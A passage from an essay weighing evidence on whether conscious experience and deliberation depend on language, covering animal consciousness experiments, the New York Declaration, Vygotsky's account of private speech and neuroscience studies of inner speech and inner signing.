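Morin quotes another former patient, who said that for four or five weeks after going into hospital he had "simply existed" and could not worry about the future or anticipate it, "at least not with words". He may have been unable to think about the future at all, or only unable to talk to himself about it. Alexander and colleagues note that nobody knows how common Taylor's experience is among people with aphasia. To separate the effects of lost inner speech from those of the other damage, researchers would need to find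 patients who had lost inner speech and little else, and test their self-awareness while the loss lasted, using tasks that don't require words.

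## The view that experience is older than language

The people with aphasia had all learned a language before they lost it, so they can't show whether a creature that never learns one has experiences. Animals are a better test, if we can find out what they experience. Most people believe that a thorn in a dog's paw hurts the dog. If they are right, Dennett's subject claim is false, because no dog has a language.

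*The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* dates the beginning of consciousness to more than 500 million years ago, when no animal could talk. A sceptic can object that people perceive many things unconsciously, so early fish may have perceived everything that way. The paper argues that unconscious vision in people is brief, inflexible and of little use for planning, so an animal with nothing better would struggle to survive. But this assumes that unconscious vision would be as poor in a fish as it is in people. Perhaps a fish's unconscious vision is as useful to it as conscious vision is to people. Researchers need to know more about what particular animals can do to make progress on this question.

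### What the New York Declaration says

On 19 April 2024, a group of scientists and philosophers published the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, which is only three paragraphs long. It makes three claims:

1. There is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds.
2. There is at least a "realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates, including reptiles, amphibians and fishes, and in many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects.
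3. Where there is a realistic possibility that an animal has conscious experience, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

The first claim is much stronger than the second. Someone who thinks crabs probably feel nothing, but wouldn't be astonished to learn otherwise, could accept the second. Even the first does not express certainty, as The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* pointed out.

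The philosopher Kristin Andrews, who helped initiate the declaration, explained that a review paper would have given only its authors' views, while a declaration could show that many experts agreed. More than 280 researchers signed at first, and the total later reached 480. These numbers show that the view is respectable, but not how many experts reject it, because the invitation to sign was addressed to people who already agreed.

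An opinion article in The Transmitter (2024), a neuroscience news site, called the declaration a "broad overstatement" that could harm research. In *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* (2024), the neurobiologist Yoram Gutfreund argued that science can't establish whether animals are conscious, now or in the future, because researchers can observe only behaviour and brain activity.

The declaration is about having experience, not thinking in words. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who helped write its background document, told The Hill that he doesn't expect other animals to have a verbal inner monologue like his. He thinks they may have forms of consciousness that people lack, such as a bat's experience of navigating a dark forest by echoes. One can therefore accept both the declaration and the vehicle claim.

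### Seen and unseen

People with blindsight can guess where a light is although they say they see nothing. In 1995, the neuroscientists Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig looked for the same condition in macaques whose primary visual cortex was missing on one side of the brain, which affects vision on the opposite side. The monkeys could locate lights on the affected side when they had to, but when they could also report that there had been no light, they gave that answer instead. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* summarises the result by saying that the monkeys behaved "as if they were unaware" of the lights.

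The monkeys may simply have found these lights faint. A man who barely heard his phone might say he didn't hear it, but guess correctly that it came from the kitchen. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, tested this possibility with two macaques. The monkeys had to locate a light in one task and report whether there was one in the other. Both tasks used identical lights and a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on how willing an animal is to answer yes. On the affected side, the monkeys were significantly better at locating lights than at reporting them. This difference disappeared with very faint lights on the healthy side, so faintness alone doesn't explain the result on the affected side.

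The loss of the ability to report a light concerns access consciousness. The argument that it also concerns phenomenal consciousness relies on an analogy with people. The same damage removes the experience of seeing in people, so it probably removes an experience that healthy monkeys have. In *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight*, Cowey and Stoerig (1997) asked whether the monkeys lose "the phenomenal representation" of the things they respond to.

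A defender of the language view can reply that the monkey's "no light" response is a trained action, not a report of an experience. On this account, the damage destroyed one route by which vision controls behaviour and spared another, and neither route need involve experience in a monkey. This is possible, but the defender must then say that the same piece of cortex supports the same abilities in both species, yet contributes to experience only in the species that talks.

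Researchers have since tried the method on mice. In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* (2026), a mouse could run to a target on the right or opt out by running to a central target. A mouse with blindsight should run to the centre when that target is available, as if nothing had appeared on the right, but run right when it is not. Running to the centre replaces the monkey's "no light" response, so the same doubt about what the response means applies at least as much.

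Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, compared how people and monkeys respond to seen and unseen things, without relying on subjects with brain damage. They showed 36 people two treasure chests on a screen. A star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people soon learned to pick the opposite chest. In other trials, the star was on the screen for only 17 or 33 thousandths of a second before another image masked it, and people said they hadn't seen it. They then did worse than chance, choosing correctly less than half the time, so the star must have drawn them to the wrong chest.

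Rhesus monkeys did the same. They learned the rule when the star was easy to see, but when it appeared only briefly they were right just 43.5 per cent of the time and didn't improve over hundreds of trials. Chance alone would produce a result like this about twice in ten thousand attempts. *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys*, the full report of the team's seven experiments, concludes that monkeys have "functional human-like visual awareness".

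The psychologist Robert Hampton is less convinced. In *Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?*, Hampton (2021) points out that people can learn grammatical rules and skilled movements unconsciously, so it is odd to suppose that they need consciousness "simply to look away from a star". He also rejects the team's claim to have found a double dissociation, a standard way of showing that two mental systems are separate. A double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two kinds of performance, but the team varied only the star's duration, in one kind of task.

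Gutfreund offers an explanation that a defender of the language view could adopt. Any sudden flash attracts an animal's attention automatically. A longer flash also produces a signal strong enough to reach working memory, and working memory can override the automatic response. On this account, the monkey needs a strong signal to follow the rule but doesn't need to experience the star. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that the monkey has access consciousness than that it has phenomenal consciousness.

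Even the human half of the comparison is open to dispute. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, tested people with masked images and found no evidence of unconscious perception. Whenever participants could tell the images apart, their confidence reflected it. If the same is true of the masked star, people may have glimpsed it and then said they hadn't. The experiment would then separate clear from faint experiences instead of conscious from unconscious perception. That would undermine the method, but it wouldn't help the language view, since it gives no reason to think that monkeys experience neither star.

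### Knowing that one has forgotten

A student who skips an exam question because she doesn't know the answer is using metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes two ways people can judge what they know, only one of which depends on private access to their own minds. A psychologist asked whether she remembers the title of B. F. Skinner's first book has to search her memory. If a friend asks whether she could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, she can say yes because she is an expert, and the friend could have worked that out too.

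In the first study of metacognition in an animal, published in 1995, a dolphin pressed one paddle if a tone was exactly 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let it skip to an easy trial, and it used this mostly when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. The dolphin may have felt unsure, but the study didn't rule out other explanations. It could have learned that tones in this range seldom earned a reward, or noticed its own hesitation. Or it may have pressed the third paddle because neither of the others attracted it strongly.

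Hampton designed his own experiment, published in 2001, to exclude such explanations. A rhesus monkey saw an image and then waited. On some trials, the monkey could choose whether to take a memory test before the test appeared. A correct answer earned a favourite food, while declining earned a less attractive food for certain. On other trials, the monkey had to take the test. Monkeys did better on the tests they had chosen than on the compulsory ones. They declined more often after a longer wait, and nearly always declined when Hampton had shown them no image.

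The monkeys couldn't have learned to avoid particular images, because Hampton used new ones every day. They also couldn't have noticed themselves hesitating over the answers, because they chose before they saw any. He tentatively concludes that they probably consulted their own memories. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) reviews the later work and finds strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories.

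A defender of the language view can accept all this, because consulting a memory may not require experiencing anything. Hampton himself suggests a monkey might use a "memory flag", an internal signal that a memory is present without any awareness of what is in it. The signal could work like a car's fuel gauge, which registers a low tank without the car feeling anything. Hampton says introspection is closely connected with consciousness in people but may not need it. In *Explicit memory and cognition in monkeys*, Hampton, Engelberg and Brady (2020) therefore study what an animal can do with access to its memories and leave aside what having them is like.

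Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence of access consciousness and of a simple kind of self-monitoring. It doesn't refute Bermúdez, since a monkey that checks whether it remembers an image isn't asking whether one thought follows from another. It is harder to reconcile with Dennett's 2005 claim that without the abilities that come with silent self-talk, events in the nervous system would leave no memories. The monkeys clearly remembered an event and could use the fact that they did. Dennett could answer that he meant a whole set of abilities, including musing and rehearsing, and that the monkeys have shown only part of one of them.

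Capuchin monkeys show much weaker signs of monitoring their memories, even when tested with the same procedures, and the evidence for pigeons and dogs is weak. Rats do better, although the evidence is limited. Metacognition is probably a particular skill that an animal can lack without lacking experience, since it would be strange to conclude that rats have richer experiences than dogs.

### Crows and a faint light

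The ancestors of birds and mammals separated more than 300 million years ago, and birds' brains are laid out differently from mammals' brains. In 2020, Andreas Nieder and colleagues recorded from single neurons in two carrion crows while the birds watched for a faint light. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes the light as close to the limit of what a crow can perceive. The birds sometimes missed the light and sometimes responded as if they had seen it when it wasn't there.

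After a short delay, a coloured signal showed the crow how to answer. One colour meant it should respond if it had seen the light, and another meant it should respond if it hadn't. The bird couldn't know whether "yes" would mean moving or keeping still until the colour appeared, so activity during the delay couldn't have been preparation for a particular movement.

The neurons were in an area that researchers compare to the prefrontal cortex of mammals. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* distinguishes two kinds. Some neurons responded about 225 milliseconds after the light appeared, and their activity tracked its brightness. Others became active later, from about 380 milliseconds, and their activity tracked the answer the crow was about to give. These later neurons were active when the crow detected the light, and also when it wrongly answered that there had been a light.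 Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, takes this to mean that a bird's brain can carry out the calculations needed for consciousness in much the same way as a primate's.

Gutfreund thinks the neurons' activity shows only how the crow reached a decision. If an animal responds differently to the same light on two occasions, something in its brain must have been different. The same is true of an unreliable smoke alarm that goes off on some evenings and not others with the same amount of smoke. Its circuits are in a different state when it goes off, but nobody thinks the alarm consciously sees the smoke.

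Unlike a smoke alarm, the crow can remember whether it detected a light, wait for a colour and then work out what to do. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of access consciousness in Block's sense. Nieder's team admitted that they didn't know whether crows also have phenomenal consciousness. A defender of the language view can therefore accept that the crow's brain holds the information "light" or "no light" and uses it flexibly, but deny that the bird experiences either.

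*Conscious birds* (Maldarelli and Güntürkün, 2025) compares the evidence on birds with three leading theories of consciousness. According to recurrent processing theory, a basic experience of seeing arises when signals loop back within the brain's sensory areas, and the ability to report it comes when the loops extend further forward. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. In integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system is more than the sum of its parts.

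*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025), which introduces the collection in which that paper appeared, concludes that the bird evidence so far fits all three theories, so it can't show which is right. But none of the three requires language, so if any of them is true, a crow could consciously see without having language. The overview is more cautious about self-awareness in birds, partly because few have passed the mirror test.

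### Can a test made for people work on animals?

All four experiments rely on markers, which are abilities or patterns of brain activity that go with consciousness in people. Researchers can check a marker in people by asking them what they saw. Ben-Haim's team did this with the star, then looked for the same marker in monkeys. Gutfreund calls this reasoning circular because the researchers have to assume that an animal that behaves like a person also feels as a person does, which is the question they set out to answer.

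The problem is especially serious when the question is about language. Everybody who tells a researcher that they saw a star has a language, so their answers can't show whether the marker would still accompany experience in a creature without one. Dennett could compare language to the mains supply. If an electrician tests a switch in a hundred houses that are all connected to the mains, and it always turns on the light, the test doesn't show whether the switch would work in a house that wasn't connected.

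The comparison is limited because an electrician knows why a light needs electricity, whereas nobody has explained why seeing a star would need language. A marker is also more convincing if there is some reason to connect it with experience. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* reviews an attempt by Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka to find such a marker in advanced forms of learning. They hope to avoid relying only on behaviour, which leads people to see human feelings everywhere, or insisting on a human-like cortex, which rules out most animals from the start. But people can learn a surprising amount from things they don't consciously perceive, so Ginsburg and Jablonka need a kind of learning that requires conscious perception.

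Hampton agrees that collecting more similarities won't settle whether animals are conscious. He distinguishes "inclusivists", who count each new similarity as further evidence of animal consciousness, from "agnostics", who first want to know what consciousness does. If there were something that no creature could do unconsciously, an animal that did it would have to be conscious. Crump and Birch (2021), in *Separating Conscious and Unconscious Perception in Animals*, are more optimistic about the method, and think a range of tasks like Ben-Haim's could help with animals whose consciousness is more disputed. This would answer at least part of Hampton's complaint. If a bee showed none of several unrelated abilities with the same brief flash, but all of them with the same longer flash, it would be harder to explain each result separately.

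Gutfreund thinks that no such programme can succeed, because anything an animal does might happen without feeling. Macphail can use this objection much more easily than Dennett, who doesn't believe in a feeling separate from its effects and so can't say that a monkey might do everything a conscious creature does but lack the feeling. Dennett has to name something that people can do and monkeys can't, and he has fewer candidates each time an experiment shows that monkeys have a proposed ability.

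### Who has to prove what?

Dennett held that "no version" of human subjectivity should be extended to another species "by default". He compared doing so to assuming that animals' calls have verbs and tenses. The comparison is partly circular. Verbs and tenses are parts of language, so we should not expect them in an animal without language, but whether subjectivity is also a product of language is the question in dispute.

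His opponents can say that the burden of proof is on his side. When related animals have similar nerves and respond to injury in similar ways, biologists normally expect the causes to be similar too. Anyone who thinks a burn hurts a woman but not a chimpanzee should therefore explain the difference. The usual reply is that biologists can examine a chimpanzee's nerves but not its feelings, so this rule may not apply.

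Dennett accepted that his hypothesis is as hard to prove as its denial, and Gutfreund's agnosticism implies the same. If no experiment can show that a crow has experiences, none can rule them out either, so the failure to prove animal consciousness isn't evidence that consciousness needs language. An agnostic has nothing to prove, but Dennett said he believed his hypothesis, and that belief needs as much support as its opposite.

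*Towards a comparative science of emotion* says that none of the studies of blindsight, metacognition and memory in animals offers "definitive proof" that consciousness is involved. But proof is the wrong standard, and scientists can still ask which hypothesis explains the evidence with fewer extra assumptions. The experiments fit easily with the idea that monkeys and perhaps crows experience some of what they perceive. They fit the idea that only language users do so only with an extra assumption to explain why similar brain damage and similar behaviour are linked to experience only in humans. This favours the view that experience is older than language, especially for mammals, but doesn't make it certain, because learning a language may change a brain enough to explain the difference.

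### What follows for moral standing

Dennett argued that even if language is necessary for having experiences, people may not treat animals and babies as they like. In his view, when a newborn is in pain, there isn't yet anybody whose pain it is. But he thought this no more permits people to hurt babies or animals than it permits them to abuse the bodies of people in comas, who are "definitely not conscious". He also argued that if selfhood develops gradually, there is no sharp line between "unconscious pains" and conscious ones, and both deserve moral attention.

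The comparison with comas doesn't help animals much. A nurse who slaps a man in a coma does wrong, and the natural explanation is that he was once a person with wishes about how others should treat him, that he may wake up, or that his family cares about him. None of this applies to a wild rat. Because the explanation doesn't involve pain, it also doesn't show why a vet should numb a calf's head before removing its horns. Most people would say she should do so because the removal hurts.

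A pain without a sufferer is also hard to weigh against anything else. Suppose a charity can pay either for better cages for a thousand hens or to treat ten people with migraine. It needs to know how bad the hens' pain is compared with the migraines. But if the hens' pain belongs to nobody, it isn't bad for anybody. Someone could say the pain is bad in itself, as it is bad when a fine painting rots in an empty house, but this isn't why people normally object to pain.

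Dennett's argument from gradual selfhood is better, because it lets him say that a rabbit's pain matters somewhat and a human child's matters more. But it gives a reason to care about the rabbit's pain only to the extent that the rabbit is already a subject, and so only to the extent that experience doesn't depend on language. If the rabbit's pain is entirely unconscious and always will be, the lack of a sharp line further up the scale of selfhood is no reason to care about it.

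Dennett was also right that the truth of his hypothesis doesn't depend on whether its consequences are welcome, and he accused people who reject it on purely moral grounds of wishful thinking. He was happy to give animals and small children the "benefit of the doubt" when deciding how to treat them, but he didn't think scientists should do the same in their research. Hampton, who has no stake in Dennett's theory, says much the same. When his dog yelps, he acts to stop whatever is causing it, but he wants stricter evidence before he draws a scientific conclusion. This is consistent, because a person can doubt that a danger exists and still take precautions against it.

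Many philosophers hold that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is enough to give a creature moral standing, so that its interests count for its own sake. Jeremy Bentham gave the best-known statement of this view in 1789, when he wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. On this view, a pig's pain counts morally even if the vehicle claim is true and no pig has ever consciously weighed a decision.

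The view also affects which discoveries about animals matter most. Animal Ethics' *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness stresses the ethical implications* describes garter snakes' recognition of their own scent as a sign of some self-awareness, and also mentions that octopuses avoid pain and seek relief from it. If sentience is what counts, the octopus finding matters more, because a snake could recognise its own scent without being able to suffer.

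Language can still affect how much a creature suffers. A woman waiting for an operation may dread it for weeks, which a dog doesn't do. But she also knows the pain afterwards will last only a few days, and nobody can explain that to a dog. So even if animals lack conscious deliberation, it doesn't follow that the same injury is always worse for a person.

The subject claim weakens the case for protecting animals more than the vehicle claim does, because a creature with no experiences can't be sentient. Sentience may not be the only basis for moral standing, but it is hard to see what else would protect a broiler chicken. The third part of the declaration is useful here because it requires only a realistic possibility of conscious experience. A farmer who thinks it 80 per cent likely that Dennett was right still has to allow a one-in-five chance that the calf feels the hot iron on its head,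 which is a good reason to use a local anaesthetic, given how cheap it is.

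## Does deliberation use the machinery of speech and hearing?

A dog may have feelings, but it doesn't talk itself through a decision as people often do. Two of the hypothesis's four claims are about how people do this. The auditory-route claim is that they use the same system they use to speak and hear. The internalisation claim is that talking to oneself began as talking to other people. Prehistoric conversations left no record, so the evidence for the internalisation claim comes mostly from young children.

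### Why children talk to themselves

A four-year-old doing a jigsaw says, "That goes there. No. Where's the blue one?" Her father is reading behind her, but she doesn't look round for an answer. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called this kind of talk egocentric speech in the 1920s. He thought that young children often talk without adapting to a listener because they can't yet take another person's point of view. On this account, the talk does little for the child and fades as she gets better at conversation.

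Vygotsky thought that the talk helps her with the jigsaw, and that it later becomes silent instead of fading away. If he was right, children should talk to themselves more when a task gets harder. When he and his colleagues put small obstacles in children's way, such as leaving a child who wanted to draw without the pencil he needed, private speech almost doubled. They also placed children among others who were deaf or spoke a foreign language, and so couldn't understand them. The children then talked to themselves much less, which Piaget's account gives no reason to expect. Vygotsky inferred that private speech grows out of conversation and that young children haven't yet fully separated the two. Piaget read this criticism decades later and agreed that private speech leads to inner speech.

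John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, had a simpler theory, in which children's talk just gets quieter until it becomes a whisper and then silent thought. Vygotsky objected that speech also changes as it turns inward. *Inner Speech*, a review of the psychological research by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), gives the example of the word "interview". To anyone else it means an appointment, but to someone who says it silently it may also bring up her worry, her hopes and the need to prepare. This would explain why so much inner speech consists of fragments, whereas under Watson's theory it should consist of the same full sentences people once said aloud.

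Later research mostly fits Vygotsky's sequence from social to private to inner speech. According to Geva and Fernyhough's *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (2019), private speech is most common between the ages of about four and seven and then declines. In one study, children moved rings between pegs to match a pattern. Those who talked themselves through the task more were also more likely to confuse similar-sounding words in a memory test, which is a sign of silent rehearsal. This links private speech to inner speech but doesn't show that one turns into the other. If inner speech simply replaced private speech, children who used more of one might even be expected to use less of the other.

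There are other reasons for doubt. A child who works in silence may be talking to herself inwardly, so what children say aloud is a poor measure of their inner speech. Private speech also has uses that Vygotsky's theory doesn't emphasise, such as pretend play and language practice, and adults never entirely give it up. The most serious problem is timing. Children may be able to hold speech sounds in mind from about 18 months, long before private speech peaks. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough accept that private speech therefore can't be a *necessary* stage on the way to verbal thinking, but they reply that Vygotsky was asking how children come to use language to direct themselves, not when their brains can first store a word. This is a fair defence of Vygotsky, but it weakens the internalisation claim. Conversation may explain what people use inner speech for, and why it has the form of a dialogue,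 without explaining how they are able to have it at all.

Geva and Fernyhough also look for support in brain development. The dorsal language stream is a set of fibres that connects areas for speech sounds with areas for planning speech. In one study, scans of newborns showed the branch to the premotor cortex, but not the branch to the left inferior frontal gyrus, which adults often use in inner speech. Both are visible by age seven. The timing fits Vygotsky's account, but much else matures in those seven years, and some researchers suspect that the scans fail to detect fibres that look different in infants.

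### How the brain could produce a silent voice

A man in a supermarket queue says to himself, "I forgot the milk." Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *The ConDialInt Model*, describe how he might produce this sentence. In outline, their account has six steps:

1. He forms a message, which is not yet in words, that the milk is missing from his basket.
2. He finds words and grammar for the message, and so arrives at a target for how the sentence should sound and how it should feel to say it.
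3. His brain prepares the commands that would make his lips, tongue and larynx hit that target.
4. It holds the commands back, so his mouth doesn't move.
5. A copy of the commands still reaches a system that predicts what they would have produced. This internal copy, with the prediction based on it, is the corollary discharge.
6. He experiences the prediction as a voice in his head.

Carruthers holds in his later work that the man can then interpret the voice much as he would someone else's. People also need such predictions for ordinary speech, because comparing the predicted sound with the intended one lets them catch a mistake before they make it. Grandchamp and colleagues think the same comparison gives people the feeling that they are the ones speaking.

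This account supplies a step missing from Dennett's story. His ancestor had to hear her own question, but once she asked it silently, there was no sound to hear. A predicted sound could serve the same purpose.

The account doesn't settle whether Lobina is right that people usually finish a thought before they put it into words. The six steps describe how people produce an inner sentence, not what happens after they hear it.

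The brain can also stop the process earlier. Stopping after the second step would leave words with little or no voice, and stopping after the first would leave a thought with hardly any language in it. Some researchers classify unsymbolised thinking as inner speech that stops after the first step, its most condensed form. But then any report of thinking without words would count as very condensed inner speech, which would make it too easy to defend the view that people always deliberate in inner speech. The first step could equally be called a thought, with speech starting only at the second.

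People who recite tongue-twisters in their heads notice slips, such as "leaf" for "reef". The psychologists Oppenheim and Dell found that these slips tend to produce real words, as slips of the tongue do, which suggests that people select words and sounds even when they are silent. Slips of the tongue also tend to swap sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, like *r* and *l*. Oppenheim and Dell didn't find this tendency in silent recitation, but another team did, so it remains unclear how much people plan mouth movements when they talk to themselves silently.

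Some patients with brain damage speak badly but keep their inner speech, which is easy to explain if the damage affects only the last stages of speaking aloud. Others speak well but have badly impaired inner speech. If inner speech were just ordinary speech that stops early, anyone who could speak aloud should also have inner speech. Geva and Fernyhough conclude that inner speech and speaking aloud depend on partly different mechanisms. Perhaps the patients who speak well can plan a sentence but can't imagine how it sounds without actually hearing it.

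### Keeping a digit in mind

The psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed the most influential theory of how people remember words for a few seconds. They divided working memory into a central executive, which directs attention, and two storage systems, one for sights and positions and one for speech sounds. The store for speech sounds, called the phonological loop, consists of a memory trace that fades within one or two seconds and silent rehearsal that renews it.

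When the woman multiplying 28 by 8 carries the six, her memory of the sound "six" starts to fade at once, so she repeats it silently while she works out the next step. If she had to recite the days of the week aloud during the sum, she would find it harder to rehearse the six and might forget it.

Several findings support the theory. People remember fewer words from a list if the words take longer to say, and they confuse words that sound alike. They also confuse pictures whose names sound alike if they have been naming the pictures to themselves. Repeating words aloud disrupts memory for words, while tapping out a spatial pattern disrupts memory for positions, so words and positions seem to be stored separately.

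The loop is good evidence that people use speech sounds in some of their thinking. But in this example it only keeps "six" available. Adding six to sixteen is a different operation, and the theory doesn't imply that the loop performs it.

### Listening for the prediction

Nobody can record an inner voice directly, so researchers study how it changes the brain's response to a real sound heard at the same moment. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's own voice while they speak than to a recording of the same sounds, presumably because the brain predicts the sounds of its own speech. If it also predicts the sound of inner speech, that prediction should weaken its response to a matching external sound.

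Scott's doctoral thesis, *Speech imagery as corollary discharge*, reports two effects of this kind. When people imagined a speech sound in time with an ambiguous one, they tended to hear the ambiguous sound as the imagined one. The second effect, which Scott published in 2013 as *Corollary Discharge Provides the Sensory Content of Inner Speech*, depends on how one speech sound can alter the way people hear the next. For example, a syllable halfway between "da" and "ga" sounds more like "ga" after "al" than after "ar". Scott found that the first sound had less influence when listeners imagined it while hearing it, as if it had become fainter.

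Imagining a sound makes people readier to hear it but also reduces its impact. Scott thinks one prediction can produce both effects, though they may look inconsistent. It prepares the auditory system for certain features, and those features then have less impact because they were expected. *Does the corollary discharge provide the sensory content of inner speech?*, a preregistered replication of the 2013 study, objects on more practical grounds that Scott tested silent speech, in which people visibly move their mouths, rather than inner speech proper.

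In *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017) told 42 volunteers to keep their mouths still while they watched a line move across a screen towards a fixed line. In some blocks, the volunteers had to say "ba" or "bi" in their heads at the moment the lines met. At that moment, a man's voice in their headphones also said "ba" or "bi", with equal probability. In other blocks, they only listened. The researchers measured the N1, an electrical response from the auditory cortex that occurs about a tenth of a second after a sound and is larger for louder sounds.

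When the silent syllable matched the one in the headphones, the N1 was about one microvolt smaller than when people only listened, but there was no reduction when the two syllables differed. The effect was modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, so roughly a third of the volunteers would have shown no reduction or an increase. But *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram* (2025) reports a near-perfect replication. *Inner speech is accompanied by a temporally-precise and content-specific corollary discharge* adds that the reduction disappears if the sound comes before or after the silent syllable.

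Patel proposed a different explanation, that someone preparing to say "ba" may come to expect "ba", and people's brains respond less to sounds they expect. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, tested this on 70 students. They showed the students "ba", "bi" or "fo" on a screen and asked them to remember it, but not to say it silently when the sound came. The N1 was no smaller when the sound matched the syllable on the screen, so a reminder of a syllable isn't enough to reduce it. But a reminder may create a weaker expectation than preparing to produce the syllable at an exact moment. A more demanding test would have to create an equally strong expectation without any inner speech.

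Reviewers of *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* also objected that the voice in the headphones belonged to someone else. If a woman's brain predicts how she would sound, a man's "ba" should be a poor match. The N1 still shrank, so the brain probably predicts the syllable more than the voice. That is still a prediction about speech sounds, but a less detailed one than an inner recording of one's own voice would be.

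These experiments support the view that inner speech involves a prediction, but they don't establish that the prediction is the voice people hear. Someone who talks aloud makes the same kind of prediction and doesn't hear a second voice. Scott suggests that humans have put this predictive signal to a new use in inner speech. *Inner speech and the body error theory* (2024) offers a rival explanation, in which the inner voice is an illusion. On this account, the brain combines slight activity in the speech muscles with a real sound, such as a breath, and the result seems to be a word.

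Some inner voices may come from memory rather than planned speech. Ma and Tian (2019), in *Distinct Mechanisms of Imagery Differentially Influence Speech Perception*, refer to their earlier finding that imagining speaking and imagining hearing someone speak change the brain's response to sounds in opposite directions. They suggest that people construct imagined speaking from a plan to speak and retrieve imagined hearing from memory. A man who "hears" his mother tell him to take a coat may be remembering her voice rather than silently imitating it.

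Saying "ba" on cue is also very different from weighing up a decision. Geva and Fernyhough describe the only scanning study they know of that directly compared inner speech on request with spontaneous inner speech. The left inferior frontal gyrus was active only when the inner speech was requested. Most of what researchers know about the machinery of inner speech comes from people who were following instructions, unlike the woman who asks herself what a party will be like.

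### When the voice seems to be someone else's

If people recognise their inner speech as their own because they predict it, a fault in the prediction could make it seem to come from someone else. Many researchers suspect that this is why some people with schizophrenia hear voices. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* (2014) argued that the electrical recordings made up to then didn't support the standard version of this idea, though researchers often cited them as evidence for it.

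Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, have since repeated the "ba" and "bi" experiment in Sydney and Hong Kong with patients who have schizophrenia or a related disorder. The table shows how each group's N1 differed from its N1 when only listening, as effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Group | People | Silent syllable matches the sound | Silent syllable differs |
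|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults, 2017 | 42 | Smaller (0.43) | No reliable difference |
| Healthy adults, 2025 | 43 | Smaller (0.38) | No reliable difference |
| Patients who currently hear voices | 55 | Larger (0.41) | No reliable difference |
| Patients who don't currently hear voices | 44 | No reliable difference | Smaller (0.43) |

In patients who heard voices, matching inner speech made the brain respond more strongly to the sound. Whitford and colleagues suggest that this extra response makes it hard to tell an inner voice from an outer one. The result fits the general idea, but the researchers had expected the effect to be missing in these patients, not reversed, and the other patients to respond like healthy adults.

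The link with the severity of the voices is also unclear. Patients with worse voices tended to show a larger N1 for matching syllables, with a correlation of about 0.22, but the correlation was stronger, at 0.40, for syllables that *didn't* match, which nobody had predicted. The patients who heard voices also rated their own performance on the matching trials a little lower than the healthy adults did, perhaps because it is hard to say "ba" on cue while hearing another voice. The study is good evidence that hearing voices goes with an unusual relation between inner speech and hearing, but weaker evidence that the faulty prediction causes the voices, since the voices could also disturb the prediction.

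Producing inner speech and recognising it as one's own may be separate abilities. If so, a person must recognise the words in her head as her own, and not merely have them, to be the author of a deliberation.

### Silent signing

Everything so far concerns people who can hear. Nobody doubts that people who have been deaf from birth and grew up with a sign language can deliberate. They have no speech sounds to predict, so deliberation doesn't need them. Langland-Hassan and Dennett both word their claims to allow for signers, but it matters which parts of the system signers share with speakers.

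The clearest evidence comes from signers' working memory. In the late 1990s, the psychologists Margaret Wilson and Karen Emmorey tested deaf users of American Sign Language. The signers remembered fewer signs when the signs had similar features, such as handshape, just as hearing people remember fewer words that sound alike. Making irrelevant hand movements also disrupted the signers' memory, much as reciting the days of the week disrupts a hearing person's. A deaf woman doing the same multiplication could therefore keep the six in mind by silently repeating a sign. The kind of rehearsal hearing people do with the phonological loop seems to need a language with small repeatable parts, but not sound.

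There is much less research on inner signing itself, apart from the brain imaging that links it to a frontal region used in inner speech. Grandchamp and colleagues limit their account to spoken language because there is so little data on signers, but they speculate that visual elements could replace auditory ones. The replacement may not be so simple, because a speaker hears her own voice and other people's through the same ears, whereas a signer sees her own hands from behind and often doesn't look at them. She may rely more on a prediction of how her movements will feel. The account already allows for this, since the target in the second step includes both the feel and the sound of speaking.

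Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, scanned 18 native users of Japanese Sign Language, of whom 12 were deaf and six were hearing people with deaf parents. The volunteers watched signed stories and answered questions about them. They also solved puzzles made entirely of pictures. In some they picked the missing middle scene of a three-part story, and in others the missing piece of a larger picture.

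The signed stories activated the left inferior frontal gyrus and temporal areas on both sides of the brain. The team had previously found that processing sentences produced essentially the same patterns of activity in deaf signers, hearing signers and hearing people who didn't sign. This is good evidence that the brain's language system isn't tied to hearing.

Hino and colleagues go further and infer that language and thought share three systems, because the picture stories activated several of the same areas more than the missing-piece puzzles did. But a picture story also requires people to understand what the characters are doing and why, and people with severely damaged language areas can still understand pictures of events. The researchers also relied on group averages instead of locating each volunteer's language areas separately. The study also didn't test inner signing. The researchers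 assumed that people would use about the same amount of inner language in every kind of puzzle, so that comparing the puzzles would cancel it out.

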